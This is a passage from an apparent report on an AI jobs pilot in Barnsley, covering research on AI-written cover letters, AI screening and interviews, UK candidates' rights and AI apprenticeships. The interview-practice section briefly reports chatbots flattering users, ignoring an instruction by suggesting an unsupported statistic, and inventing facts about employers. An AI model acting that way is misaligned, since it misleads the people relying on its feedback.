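Economists call a careful letter a signal, meaning visible evidence of ability or interest that an employer cannot observe directly. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) explains how this works using Michael Spence's 1973 theory. Writing a letter for a particular job takes effort, but less for abler workers. Anyone could improve their chances by trying harder, but only abler workers find the extra effort worthwhile, so better letters tend to come from better workers. If software removes the effort, everyone can send a good letter and employers can no longer sort applicants by their letters.

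Many jobseekers already use AI to save effort on applications. Nathan, in *Using generative AI in job applications*, cites a 2025 survey of people early in their careers in which 43% had used AI to edit CVs and cover letters and 35% had used it to write them from scratch. FM Business Daily's *AI is Standardising CVs and Reshaping Hiring Decisions, According to Research* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 500 recruiters by the job board CV-Library, in which 81% said AI had made CVs more standardised and less distinctive. These are recruiters' impressions, however, and recruiters cannot reliably tell which CVs involved AI. Better evidence comes from a website that recorded who had used AI.

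### The Freelancer.com study

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied more than 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for short, mostly remote jobs. On 19 April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job at a click. The researchers could see who had used the tool, although employers could not. They had data on web programming and internet marketing jobs from before and after the launch.

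They measured tailoring by how much a letter's wording overlapped with the job post's, giving more weight to unusual words. This measure is crude, because a letter can score well by repeating the advert. Even so, it predicted success before the tool arrived, when a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another (a sizeable but not extreme difference) had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

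Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, counting the many people who had access but rarely used it. The estimated rise for letters written with the tool was 1.31 standard deviations. People who had written the most generic letters improved most, so the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

As it narrowed, employers paid less attention to the letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers disappeared. A callback on this site means that the employer started a private chat with the applicant. The fall began within a month and was steeper among employers who had hired on the site before. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters from people who had not used it. Workers who still tailored their letters themselves got less credit for it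 because others no longer had to put in that effort.

Access to the tool modestly raised individual users' chance of a callback, by 5.2%, from about 7.4% to 7.8% of applications, or roughly one more callback for every 260 letters. Cui and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because it does not hold up if people with and without the tool would plausibly have followed different trends anyway. The evidence that the tool changed how letters were tailored is much stronger, because that effect held up under the same check.

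Most users changed the drafts very little, and they submitted over three quarters of them within a minute. When a user spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. This fits the advice to check and rewrite drafts, but it does not prove that doing so helps, since people may take more care over jobs that already suit them.

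### Who gains and who loses

Galdin and Silbert used data from the same site to look at what would happen if employers could learn nothing about applicants from their letters. They studied coding jobs, where workers submit a price with their letter. Before AI writing tools were common, a letter one standard deviation better was worth as much to an applicant as cutting the price by $26, on bids of between $30 and $250. They used data from that period to model how workers and employers behave, then removed the letters from the model.

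In the model, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were worse off. Employers neither gained nor lost much, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

Part of the reason is that employers lost information and had little to replace it. Apart from the letter, what they could see about a worker, including ratings from past jobs, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The rest of the reason is that able workers tended to need higher pay to make a job worth doing, so they lost out once applicants could compete only on price.

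This is a simulation of an extreme case, and the site did not reach it in the months Cui and colleagues studied. They found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled. Employers still gave some weight to tailoring when choosing whom to contact, and relied more than before on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. If Galdin and Silbert are right that those scores reveal little, employers may have moved to a poor substitute. The change also favours people with a record on the site over newcomers, however able.

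### Help that makes the facts clearer

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) worked with a large online labour market in the summer of 2021. They randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a program that underlined spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and clumsy phrasing in their profiles and suggested corrections. Unlike generative AI, it did not write the text for them.

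Among people whose profiles the site approved, those who had the program's help were 8% more likely to find work in their first month. Only about 3% of those without it found work in that time, so this comes to about one extra person hired for every 400 helped. Those with help did not send more applications or ask for different pay than those without. The program improved spelling mainly among weaker spellers.

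Employers gave the workers they hired who had had help with their writing an average rating of 8.84 out of ten, almost exactly the same as the rest. If good spelling were valuable only as a signal of ability, employers would have rated these workers lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing made it easier for employers to see what people could do, which they call the "clarity view".

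Paula's letter shows why clear writing can be useful to an employer even when it doesn't set an applicant apart. An employer learns something from her account of the taps, and would still learn it if every other applicant had also written clearly about a problem they had solved. "Proven track record" only ever showed that the writer could produce that sort of sentence, which anyone can now do with AI.

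Even clear writing gives an applicant less of an advantage when other applicants write clearly too. Suppose 50 people apply for one job and the employer interviews five. If AI helps only Paula, she might rise from twelfth place to fourth and get an interview. If it helps all 50, the employer still interviews five. Those five may be better suited to the job, because the employer has understood everyone's experience, but somebody who would otherwise have been interviewed may miss out. The 2021 experiment could not measure how far the extra hires came at the expense of other jobseekers, a problem known as displacement.

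### When AI reads the CV

Some employers now use AI to sort applications, and it may favour writing like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this using 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. Several AI models each wrote a new version of the summary at the top of the CV, then chose between that version and the human one. For most of the larger models, the bias towards their own version was between 67% and 82%, after allowing for differences in writing quality. A bias of 67% means that a model would pick its own summary about 84 times in 100 when the two were equally good.

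In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same AI model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs without AI. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

This finding doesn't justify letting AI write the whole CV. The models were given only two summaries of the same person, without the rest of the CV or a job to compare them with, and had to choose one. A real screening system has to compare different people, whose experience should matter more than their phrasing. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind those of late 2026, which may behave differently. Xu and colleagues found that employers could reduce the bias, in some cases by more than half, by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by combining its vote with those of smaller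 models. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, if it uses one at all, and models did not consistently choose their own writing over that of other AI models, so Paula has little to gain from guessing which one the employer uses.

### From online freelancing to jobs in Barnsley

Employers on Freelancer.com hire much as employers do elsewhere. They receive applications, use them to judge who is suitable, and talk to a few applicants. Cui and colleagues think letters could lose their value in the same way elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason why Barnsley would be an exception. But the effect could be larger or smaller there, for several reasons.

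Employers can see a freelancer's reviews beside the letter, but a warehouse worker in Barnsley has no such reviews. The council, for example, asks for references only after shortlisting, so references cannot help it decide whom to shortlist. Employers who trust letters less may therefore rely more on work history, detailed forms, tests, telephone calls or personal contacts.

The number of applications could also be a bigger problem for British employers than it was on Freelancer.com, which limits how many bids a member can make in a month. That limit may be why the tool did not bring a flood of applications. Most British employers cannot impose one, and claimants who have to show a work coach that they are actively looking for work have a reason to send many applications.

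The effect on wages is less likely to apply to Paula. The workers Galdin and Silbert studied could undercut each other, but the wholesaler has probably fixed the pay before she applies. If letters stop helping it choose, it may hire someone less suitable, but it usually won't pay them less.

The Freelancer.com data also come from 2023, when AI-written tailored letters were still new. By the time the pilot was due to begin, employers had had more than three years to adjust. Its participants are less likely to gain an edge from AI than to catch up with applicants who already use it. Catching up would still help people whose spelling or nerves have kept employers from seeing their good experience. Paula has six recent years of warehouse work to write about, but someone who has been out of work for most of that time could learn the same method and still have much less to list.

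## Using AI to prepare for interviews and for the workplace

Paula's letter got her an interview with the wholesaler next week, her first in more than six years. The UK government named practising interview questions as one of the uses of AI for the pilot.

### A practice interview, step by step

Paula gives a chatbot the job description, the letter she sent and her list of experience, again without her name and address. Then she types:

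> Interview me for this job. Ask one question at a time, based on the job description, and wait for my answer. After each answer, tell me whether I answered the question, gave a real example, made clear what I did myself and said how it turned out. Quote the weak parts. Do not write answers for me or add facts.

She asks the chatbot for one question at a time because a full list would let her read ahead. She answers aloud in voice mode because typing would let her polish each sentence, which she can't do in an interview.

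The second question is about a time she found a mistake and put it right. Paula says:

> We had some taps go missing on the system, so we looked into it and got it sorted. I'm quite organised, so I'm good at things like that. Stuff was always ending up in the wrong place there, to be honest.

The chatbot replies that "we looked into it" hides what Paula did, that "got it sorted" gives no result, and that the last sentence criticises her old firm without helping her. It asks how she found the taps. This reminds her of something she had left off her list, which is that she compared the codes on two boxes and saw that they differed by one digit. Despite her instructions, the chatbot also suggests adding a percentage for how far stock errors fell. She leaves it out, as she did the 35% in her draft letter. Her second attempt is better:

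> The system said we had forty mixer taps, but nobody could find them. I checked the bays for similar models and compared the codes on the boxes. Two of the codes were one digit apart, and people were putting both taps in the same bay. I showed my supervisor, who changed the labels.

This takes about twenty seconds to say and leaves the interviewer room to ask more. Paula repeats the exercise with the question worded differently, then moves on to the question she dreads. She admitted in her letter that she had never built an Excel formula, so somebody will probably ask about it. Her first answer is mostly an apology. It would be stronger if she said what she has learned since applying, so she has a good reason to spend an evening on a free Excel lesson before the interview.

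### Flattery, scripts and invented facts

Chatbots tend to praise people. If Paula asked "Was that good?", the chatbot would probably say yes, even after her first answer about the taps. Fixed criteria help, and she can also test the chatbot by giving a deliberately poor answer to see whether it criticises it. But a chatbot told to find faults will keep finding them, so she should stop once the remaining criticisms are trivial.

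Practice can also turn into memorising. If Paula learns her tap answer by heart, she may recite it even when the interviewer asks about a disagreement with a colleague. It is safer to remember a few prompts ("forty taps, codes, labels") and find the words on the day.

Chatbots also invent facts about employers. Suppose Paula asks one about the wholesaler and reads that the firm has just opened a depot in Doncaster. If she mentions the depot at her interview and it does not exist, she will look careless, which matters because the job is largely checking things. She checks the firm's website first, finds no mention of the depot and leaves it out.

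A mock interview with a person is better for someone who freezes in front of strangers, or who has to explain a long illness or a criminal record. A person who has hired people can judge how an explanation comes across and notice if a candidate never looks up. The chatbot is better for repeated practice, because it is available at any hour and people are not embarrassed to make mistakes in front of it.

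Jobseekers also benefit from knowing what a good answer is before they ask AI to judge one. RHACC, an adult college in London, designed its two-hour workshop on practising with AI for people who have already taken its ordinary interview workshop. *AI Academy*, a course for jobseekers run by the employment-support company Ingeus, covers interview preparation as one of five topics in group sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Ingeus reports that participants' confidence rose by almost 98% in its own pilot. But people can become more confident without getting better at interviews, and there is little evidence that practising with a chatbot leads to more job offers.

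### Live help during the interview

During video interviews, some candidates run a program that listens to the questions and displays answers for them to read out. Practising with AI beforehand helps candidates recall and explain their own experience, but with these programs the employer hears answers that are not the candidate's own. Permission to use AI in a written application does not automatically cover the interview.

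A Manchester recruitment boss quoted in Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) says that delays, filler phrases and unnatural language can give these candidates away. The article also cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment. That figure includes suspicions and misconduct other than using AI in interviews, and it comes from a body concerned with hiring students and graduates.

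Pauses can also come from nerves or a bad connection, so employers will sometimes suspect honest people. A candidate who needs captions or other software because of a disability should agree its use with the employer beforehand. Anyone who wants to use notes can also ask beforehand.

### When AI asks the questions

Paula's interviewer will be a person, but if she applied to a large call centre, it might be an AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a trial in which applicants for customer service jobs spoke to a voice program called Anna AI, which told them at the start that it was not human. It asked about their eligibility, career goals, experience and education, adapted its follow-up questions to their answers, and let them ask about the job. They then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed both the interview and the test and decided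 whether to make an offer.

The recruitment platform micro1 uses a longer format, with a conversation of 30 to 40 minutes and a short coding task for technical jobs. According to Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, recruiters receive an overall score out of 100, a score from automated checks for cheating, and a rating for each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". They also get a link to the video and transcript, but typically do not open it.

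Other employers send candidates a list of questions and ask them to record their answers without an interviewer. Software or a recruiter marks the recordings later.

Paula's practice sessions would prepare her well for any of these, especially if she did them aloud. She would also need a quiet room, a working microphone and a contact at the firm in case the system failed. If the recruiter may see only a rating, it makes sense for her to name each skill and give the example in full, because a hint that a person might follow up could go unnoticed. She should also finish the interview, because recruiters in one of micro1's trials ignored applicants who had skipped the AI interview, even though they were free to choose them.

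### The two micro1 experiments

In a paper first titled *Better Together*, Aka and colleagues reported two randomised experiments on whether AI interviews help employers choose candidates. The first drew 4,323 applications for four technical jobs. All the applicants were invited to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. The researchers then split this group in half at random. Recruiters for one half saw each person's CV and a computer-generated score for it, while recruiters for the other half also saw the AI's report. Both sets of recruiters drew up shortlists. Hiring managers then held the final interviews without knowing which set had chosen each candidate.

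Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. There were only 140 finalists, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior software job. About 25,500 had to take the AI interview first, and the rest went straight to a recruiter. Each route produced 35 finalists, and 19 passed from the AI route compared with 12 from the ordinary one. If the AI interview made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the finalists strengthened the evidence, but 70 finalists is still a very small sample.

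The AI interview seems to have worked partly by checking claims on CVs. About 21% of those who completed it in the second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An outside developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings and was stricter whenever they disagreed. The people who gained most in the rankings had less experience and weaker CVs, which is encouraging for jobseekers who perform better than their CVs suggest.

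The interviews placed a burden on applicants. Three quarters of those invited did not complete the interview, and applicants in the second experiment spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour that recruiters saved. A jobseeker who did a 40-minute AI interview for each of thirty applications would spend 20 hours on interviews.

These results are hard to apply to Barnsley. The jobs were all technical and mostly junior, the kind for which Aka and colleagues think AI interviews help most. They measured who passed an interview, not how well people did the job afterwards. In the second experiment, the finalists from the AI route may also have done better because only motivated people finished the first stage. Two of the four authors have posts at micro1.

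### A larger trial in customer service

Jabarian and Henkel's trial is larger, and its jobs are closer to those many people in Barnsley might apply for. It covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that 53,660 of these were in the main comparison, between applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and those assigned to a human.

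With a human interviewer, 8.70% of applicants received an offer, compared with 9.73% with the AI, or about one more offer for every 97 people. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. Much of that difference came from the extra offers, since among people who accepted one, the AI group was only 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

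They attribute this to the AI covering the required topics more consistently, which gave recruiters more information. Recruiters still had work to do, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews.

About 5% of the applicants interviewed by AI ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Yet when the researchers let a separate group choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. British jobseekers may feel differently. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter applications, and 70% preferred meeting an interviewer in person to a video call.

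The trial involved one recruitment company, and humans made every hiring decision, so it does not show that AI could safely make those decisions. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

### Bias

The evidence on bias in AI interviews is encouraging, though it comes from abroad. In the Philippines, 3.30% of surveyed applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those with a human interviewer.

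The evidence on recorded interviews is more mixed. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Roughly 85% of those with no interview continued applying, compared with about 40% of those who had to record answers alone. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recording. A separate experiment suggested that people gave up because they thought the process was unfair and expected more competition.

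A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters marked the same answers from those who finished. The format put women off, but the AI scored the women who stayed, and under-represented racial minorities, higher than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would have included over ten percentage points more women. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well at work a year later.

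Avery and colleagues also found that a candidate's first answer tended to influence how recruiters marked the rest. Paula will face a human interviewer, so she should practise her first answer more than any other.

None of this shows how an AI interview system would treat a 60-year-old with a strong Barnsley accent or a person with a stammer. Voice programs turn speech into text before they respond, and a transcription error could spoil a good answer. A disabled candidate can ask for a reasonable adjustment, such as a human interviewer.

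### Candidates' rights in the UK

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, sets out applicants' main rights in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Employers can let software make recruitment decisions, but they must tell applicants and explain how it works. An applicant whom software has rejected can ask how it reached the decision, dispute the decision and have a person review it. The ICO also expects employers to test for bias regularly, and *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026) suggests they consider doing so every month.

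Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* explains that, in the ICO's reading, the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced a general ban on automated decisions, which had exceptions, with a right to challenge them. This puts more of the burden on applicants, who have to know that software rejected them before they can object.

These rights also apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Recruiters made the decisions in both the Philippine trial and the micro1 experiments, so such an applicant in Britain might have no right to a review. The applicant could still ask the employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include a transcript of the interview.

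Fears that employers use software to read candidates' emotions in video interviews may be exaggerated. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, reports no examples of this in its *Key findings*. But those employers volunteered to talk to the regulator, and a firm with something to hide probably would not have.

### Digital tools in ordinary jobs

The pilot's other stated aim is to help people understand how employers already use digital tools in daily work. A good guide to what that could include is FutureDotNow's *AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework*, a list of 25 work tasks from a charity that promotes digital skills. The tasks fall into five areas:

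| Area | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handling information | 2 | Following the employer's rules on sharing data |
| Communicating | 3 | Using email, Teams or WhatsApp for work |
| Transacting | 3 | Filling in timesheets and holiday records |
| Problem solving | 5 | Writing clear instructions for an AI tool |
| Staying safe, legal and responsible | 12 | Recognising a suspicious link |

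Most of this is ordinary workplace computing. FutureDotNow reviewed an older list of 20 tasks with DSIT, then added AI to many of them and wrote new ones, including tasks on AI-generated scams and the limits of AI. It describes the longer list as its recommendation. DSIT agreed to take over the framework in March 2026, four months before the department was broken up.

A short course could not teach all 25 tasks properly. The government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists only six skills, including writing clear instructions and understanding the risks of AI. It would fit the pilot more easily.

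In one invented example of these tasks, software at Paula's wholesaler reads delivery notes and enters the quantities. If it records 100 boxes as 1,000, Paula has to notice the error, check the purchase order and correct the entry before somebody promises a customer stock that doesn't exist.

A home care worker who types up each visit on a phone could save ten minutes by pasting her notes into a free chatbot to tidy them, but this would send a client's health details to a company her employer has not approved. If her employer provides an AI tool for this, she can use it, but she must still check that it has not changed a dose or left out a fall.

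Bad spelling used to help people spot scam emails, but AI can now write them in perfect English. For example, a garage receptionist who gets a polite, well-spelled email with new bank details for a parts supplier can check them by ringing the supplier on the number he already has.

### What employers expect of new recruits

For FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI*, Accenture asked more than 25 employers what they expect of new recruits. The report also covers a course based on the 25 tasks. FutureDotNow says the course improved jobseekers' chances of finding work. Judith Jackson-Merrick, a managing director at Accenture, called digital confidence on the first day "non-negotiable".

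FutureDotNow also says that only a third of jobseekers can do all the essential digital work tasks, while many employers assume that recruits already have these skills and don't test for or teach them. If so, some people will pass an interview without the skills and struggle in their first week, when nobody expects to have to help them. But 25 employers is a small group, and both organisations have a stake in digital training. A Barnsley warehouse may also require much less digital skill than a national firm.

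Larger surveys suggest that new recruits are more likely to work alongside AI than to find it has taken over the job. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 54% of 506 senior managers said AI was mainly assisting staff in their organisation, and 15% said it was mainly replacing them. The survey left out firms with ten or fewer employees, and staff might answer differently from their managers.

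The Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026) reports that candidates for non-technical jobs now have to show in interviews how they would use AI tools. Paula does not need to call herself an expert. She could say that she used a chatbot to practise for the interview, that it suggested a statistic she could not back up, and that she would check its stock figures in the same way.

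## What the AI Career Launchpad teaches and what it leads to

The AI Career Launchpad is for people who want to be the one who sets up AI at work, whereas Paula wants a job in which she might use it occasionally. The UK government said the six months of training were "linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship" but did not name the apprenticeship or explain the link.

### The apprenticeship it probably comes from

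The Launchpad is most likely based on Barnsley College's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Automation Practitioner Level 4 Higher Apprenticeship*, an 18-month course that people take on day release from a job. The course prepares people for the kind of work the government described, and the college updated its course page on 4 August 2026, three weeks before the announcement. But the college does not mention the Launchpad on that page, and other Level 4 apprenticeships, such as the one for data analysts, would suit some of the same jobs.

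An apprentice is an employee, and the employer pays their wages throughout. The government has promised Launchpad learners placements, not jobs, so they probably won't be apprentices. More likely, they will take a separate course that covers part of the same material, which would give them a head start if an employer later took them on as apprentices. City & Guilds tells colleges in its handbook, *Level 4 Apprenticeship Assessment for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Automation Practitioner* (2026), to find out at the start what each new apprentice can already do.

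The college could also use "apprenticeship units", courses of one to 16 weeks that teach one part of an occupation. The UK government's *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers* announced a new unit in March 2026, alongside the full apprenticeship. These units are for adults who already have a workplace, so they would suit the Launchpad only if a placement counted as a workplace.

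### What the apprenticeship covers

The official description is *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner*, from Skills England, the government body that approves apprenticeships. Practitioners usually work in an ordinary department, such as finance or customer support, where they look for slow or repetitive tasks and improve them. They mostly use "low-code" or "no-code" tools, which let people connect ready-made steps with little or no programming.

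Skills England lists 15 duties, backed by 29 areas of knowledge, 29 skills and six behaviours. Much of this is about working with people, as apprentices learn to train colleagues, explain technical ideas plainly and listen to staff who fear for their jobs. The table groups the duties and skills. Its last column is an estimate because the Launchpad's syllabus is unpublished.

| Part of the job | What an apprentice learns to do | What six months could cover |
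|---|---|---|
| Finding problems | Map how people do a task and spot steps to improve | Most of it, given a real firm to practise on |
| Building | Compare tools, write instructions for AI and connect software | Simple workflows, but not complicated systems |
| Testing | Try a tool out, find its errors and refine it | One or two full rounds on a small project |
| Helping colleagues | Run workshops, write guides and deal with worries | Some practice on a small scale |
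| Managing risks | Apply data protection and equality law, and check for bias | The main rules, with little experience of using them |
| Monitoring | Notice when a tool gets worse and measure what it saves | Very little, because faults can take months to appear |

At three days a week for six months, the college could provide as many taught days as the whole apprenticeship, if day release means one day a week. Learners would still miss a year of seeing what happens to the tools they built once colleagues rely on them.

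### Whether learners leave with a qualification

Participants almost certainly won't leave with the full apprenticeship, which City & Guilds expects to take 18 months. BPP's *AI Automation Specialist Level 4 Key Facts* (2026) advertises the private university's faster version, but even that takes 12 months, plus three for assessment.

Apprentices must pass a written project, which covers building, testing and improving a tool, and a professional discussion about ethics, risk and working with colleagues. To get a distinction overall, they need a distinction in both. Before City & Guilds confirms a final grade, the college must declare that the apprentice has completed the minimum time and training and met any English and maths requirements. The employer must confirm that the apprentice has behaved as the job demands, for instance by raising concerns when under pressure to save money.

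Launchpad learners may receive some other certificate, but neither the government nor the college has announced one. Applicants may want to ask whether they would get one and whether the course would shorten a later apprenticeship. Someone who mainly wants a recognised qualification could consider Barnsley College's *Digital Technologies for England Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solutions and Applications HNC*, a one-year, full-time course that is also at Level 4.

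The entry requirements for the apprenticeship may give some idea of what the Launchpad will ask for. City & Guilds sets none, and the college does not require previous experience of AI. Employers are likely to want GCSEs including English and maths, according to Apprenticeship Guide's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner apprenticeship*. Adults without a grade C or 4 in those subjects may be able to study them free at the college.

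### One task from start to finish

One small project can combine the AI tools, data work and customer service that the government mentioned. Suppose Aidan, the invented 22-year-old with a computing qualification, gets a placement at a heating firm with nine staff. The owner wants to answer customers' emails faster. The firm and its figures are also invented.

Aidan starts by watching Julie, who runs the office, deal with a morning's emails. About 60 enquiries arrive each week. Julie reads each one, looks up a price or checks the diary, and replies. Then she types the customer's details into a spreadsheet and again into the booking system. Each enquiry takes her about six minutes, which adds up to about six hours a week. More than half of them ask what a boiler service costs, whether the firm covers a particular village or how soon somebody can come.

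Aidan first considers the cheapest solution, a few saved replies with no AI. But many customers ask two or three things at once, so Julie would still have to piece the answers together. A chatbot on the website could answer at night, but customers would see its mistakes before anyone at the firm did. He chooses an automation service that sends each email to an AI model, along with the price list and a list of villages, and saves the reply as a draft for Julie. It also enters the customer's details in both places. Before connecting it, he checks where the supplier stores the emails and what else it does with them, because they contain names, addresses and sometimes health details.

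He then picks 50 past enquiries, leaving out any he used while writing the instructions. He picks them at random because he might otherwise favour the tidy ones. Before Julie marks the drafts, she and he agree what counts as an error, so that neither is tempted to excuse a near miss.

| Julie's verdict | Drafts |
|---|---|
| Ready to send | 38 |
| Correct, but needs rewording | 5 |
| Wrong price | 4 |
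| Offers a date that is not free | 2 |
| Treats an emergency as routine | 1 |

Seven of the 50 drafts, or 14%, contain an error that could harm a customer or the firm. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

The wrong prices all come from an old price list, which Aidan replaces. The AI has no access to the diary, so he tells it never to offer a date. The emergency is more worrying, because when a customer wrote that her boiler was banging and the kitchen smelt odd, the AI drafted a reply offering her a service the following Thursday.

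Aidan runs a second test on 50 different emails, because repeating the first 50 would only show that he had fixed the errors he knew about. Two drafts have errors and none misses an emergency, but 50 random emails may include one emergency or none. He therefore searches two years of emails for mentions of smells, leaks and carbon monoxide alarms, finds 23, and tests the AI on those separately. It treats two as routine.

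After that result, the firm can't trust the AI to recognise an emergency. Julie will still glance at each email as it arrives and phone anyone who may be in danger. She will also approve every reply before it goes out. This takes about two minutes an email, so she saves four hours a week. If the answers about villages stay correct for several months, the firm could let the software send those without her approval.

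Skills England expects practitioners to report what a project saves, to say when automation has not helped, and to think about the staff affected. If the firm pays Julie by the hour, saving four hours of her work could cut her pay, so Aidan should raise this with the owner before the system starts. His next job might be to use the spreadsheet to find out which enquiries turn into bookings, which is the sort of data work the government had in mind.

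AI agents can now build a simple workflow like this from a written description, so knowing how to operate the software is less valuable. Somebody still has to find out how Julie works, choose a fair test and decide which errors the firm can accept. A course that spent most of its six months on the software would prepare people for the part of the job that AI is taking over fastest.

### The college's record in teaching AI

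Barnsley College has taught AI to beginners, though at a much lower level. Its Introduction to AI course is at Level 2, the level of good GCSEs. The college built the course by adapting digital skills units from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications. According to Gateway, more than 40 people completed it in its first year, in four groups. Fewer than one in five learners had a computing background.

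In *AI isn’t just for coders, it’s the new digital literacy every learner*, course leader Wright describes a 12-week programme built around one project. Learners play the administrator of a new company and use AI to draft documents such as job descriptions, payroll spreadsheets and messages to clients. They learn two checklists for writing instructions to the AI. The simpler one, PREP, stands for prepare, role, example and parameters. Tutors mark screenshots, journals and other evidence of how learners planned, tested and corrected the work, rather than marking the AI's output directly.

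That method would suit the Launchpad, where a learner's account of the seven bad drafts would reveal more than the finished workflow. But the content is far below Level 4. Barnsley College's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) and Emerging Technologies* includes registering for online banking and sharing files.

The published results are mostly anecdotes. One parent made a maths tutor for her son, and a member of the business development team halved the time it took to prepare presentations. Neither Gateway Qualifications nor Wright reports how many people started the course or how many found work after it. The Level 4 apprenticeship has no track record yet, because the first apprentices in the country began only in March 2026 and even BPP's version takes a year.

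### Whether AI skills help people get hired

Wright believes that listing AI skills on a CV always gives an applicant an edge over people who lack them. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested this with 1,725 people who had experience of hiring, most of them in the UK and the US. In August and September 2025, these recruiters compared pairs of invented CVs for office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer jobs, and chose which candidate they would rather interview. Some CVs had no AI skills, some listed them without proof, and some included a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

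If two candidates are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being picked. Listing AI skills raised that chance by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was largest for software engineers, whose chance reached 72% with a LinkedIn certificate. Office assistants had a chance of between 55% and 60%. Graphic designers who listed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing, and many recruiters for those jobs disliked the use of AI in creative work.

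Of the three jobs, office assistant is the closest match for a Launchpad learner, because the CVs mentioned automating workflows, much as Aidan did. AI skills also helped older applicants for this job. A candidate aged about 60 had roughly a 35% chance of being chosen over one aged about 32, but around 50% with a certificate in AI. This is encouraging for a scheme open to all ages.

For office assistants with less education, a university certificate multiplied the odds of being picked by about 2.8, and an unproven claim by about 2.5. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it only weakly supports Stephany and colleagues' conclusion that the certificate was clearly better. If recruiters reward an unproven claim on a CV almost as much as a certificate, people can get much of the benefit without the training, at least until employers start checking.

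Recruiters in the study who used AI every day or week strongly preferred candidates with AI skills, while those who rarely used it showed little preference. A learner applying to small firms in Barnsley could meet either kind of recruiter.

The experiment used no real vacancies, and recruiters had to choose between two similar CVs, so a gain of 10 points does not mean 10 more interviews for every 100 applications. A Microsoft institute funded the study. Evidence from real vacancies is less favourable. In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to British employers, adding advanced AI qualifications to some at random, and found no significant overall difference in the number of interviews offered.

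There were signs of a benefit in marketing and engineering, but none in IT, finance, human resources or logistics. In marketing, 16% of applications with AI qualifications led to an interview offer, compared with 7% of the rest. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), an economist's commentary, warns against reading much into the gains, since a study that compares many kinds of job will find some differences by chance. It adds that the applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, so employers may value these skills more now. In a follow-up survey, people with hiring experience took the qualifications as a sign of better technical skills but weaker social skills. Aidan could counter the impression of weaker social skills by describing how he worked with Julie.

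Another British trial had a very different result. Nick Drydakis sent applications from economics students to more than 1,300 firms, according to IZA, a labour economics institute. Students who had taken a module on AI in business were 22.7 percentage points more likely to get an interview. They were university students who drew attention to the module in their cover letters, so the result may not apply to adults retraining at a college. Cao et al. (2026), in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, registered a newer experiment with fictitious applications, due to run until August 2026, but do not appear to have published results.

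These studies suggest that AI skills are worth putting on a CV for office work, but they do not show that a six-month course leads to a job.

### Demand for these jobs in South Yorkshire

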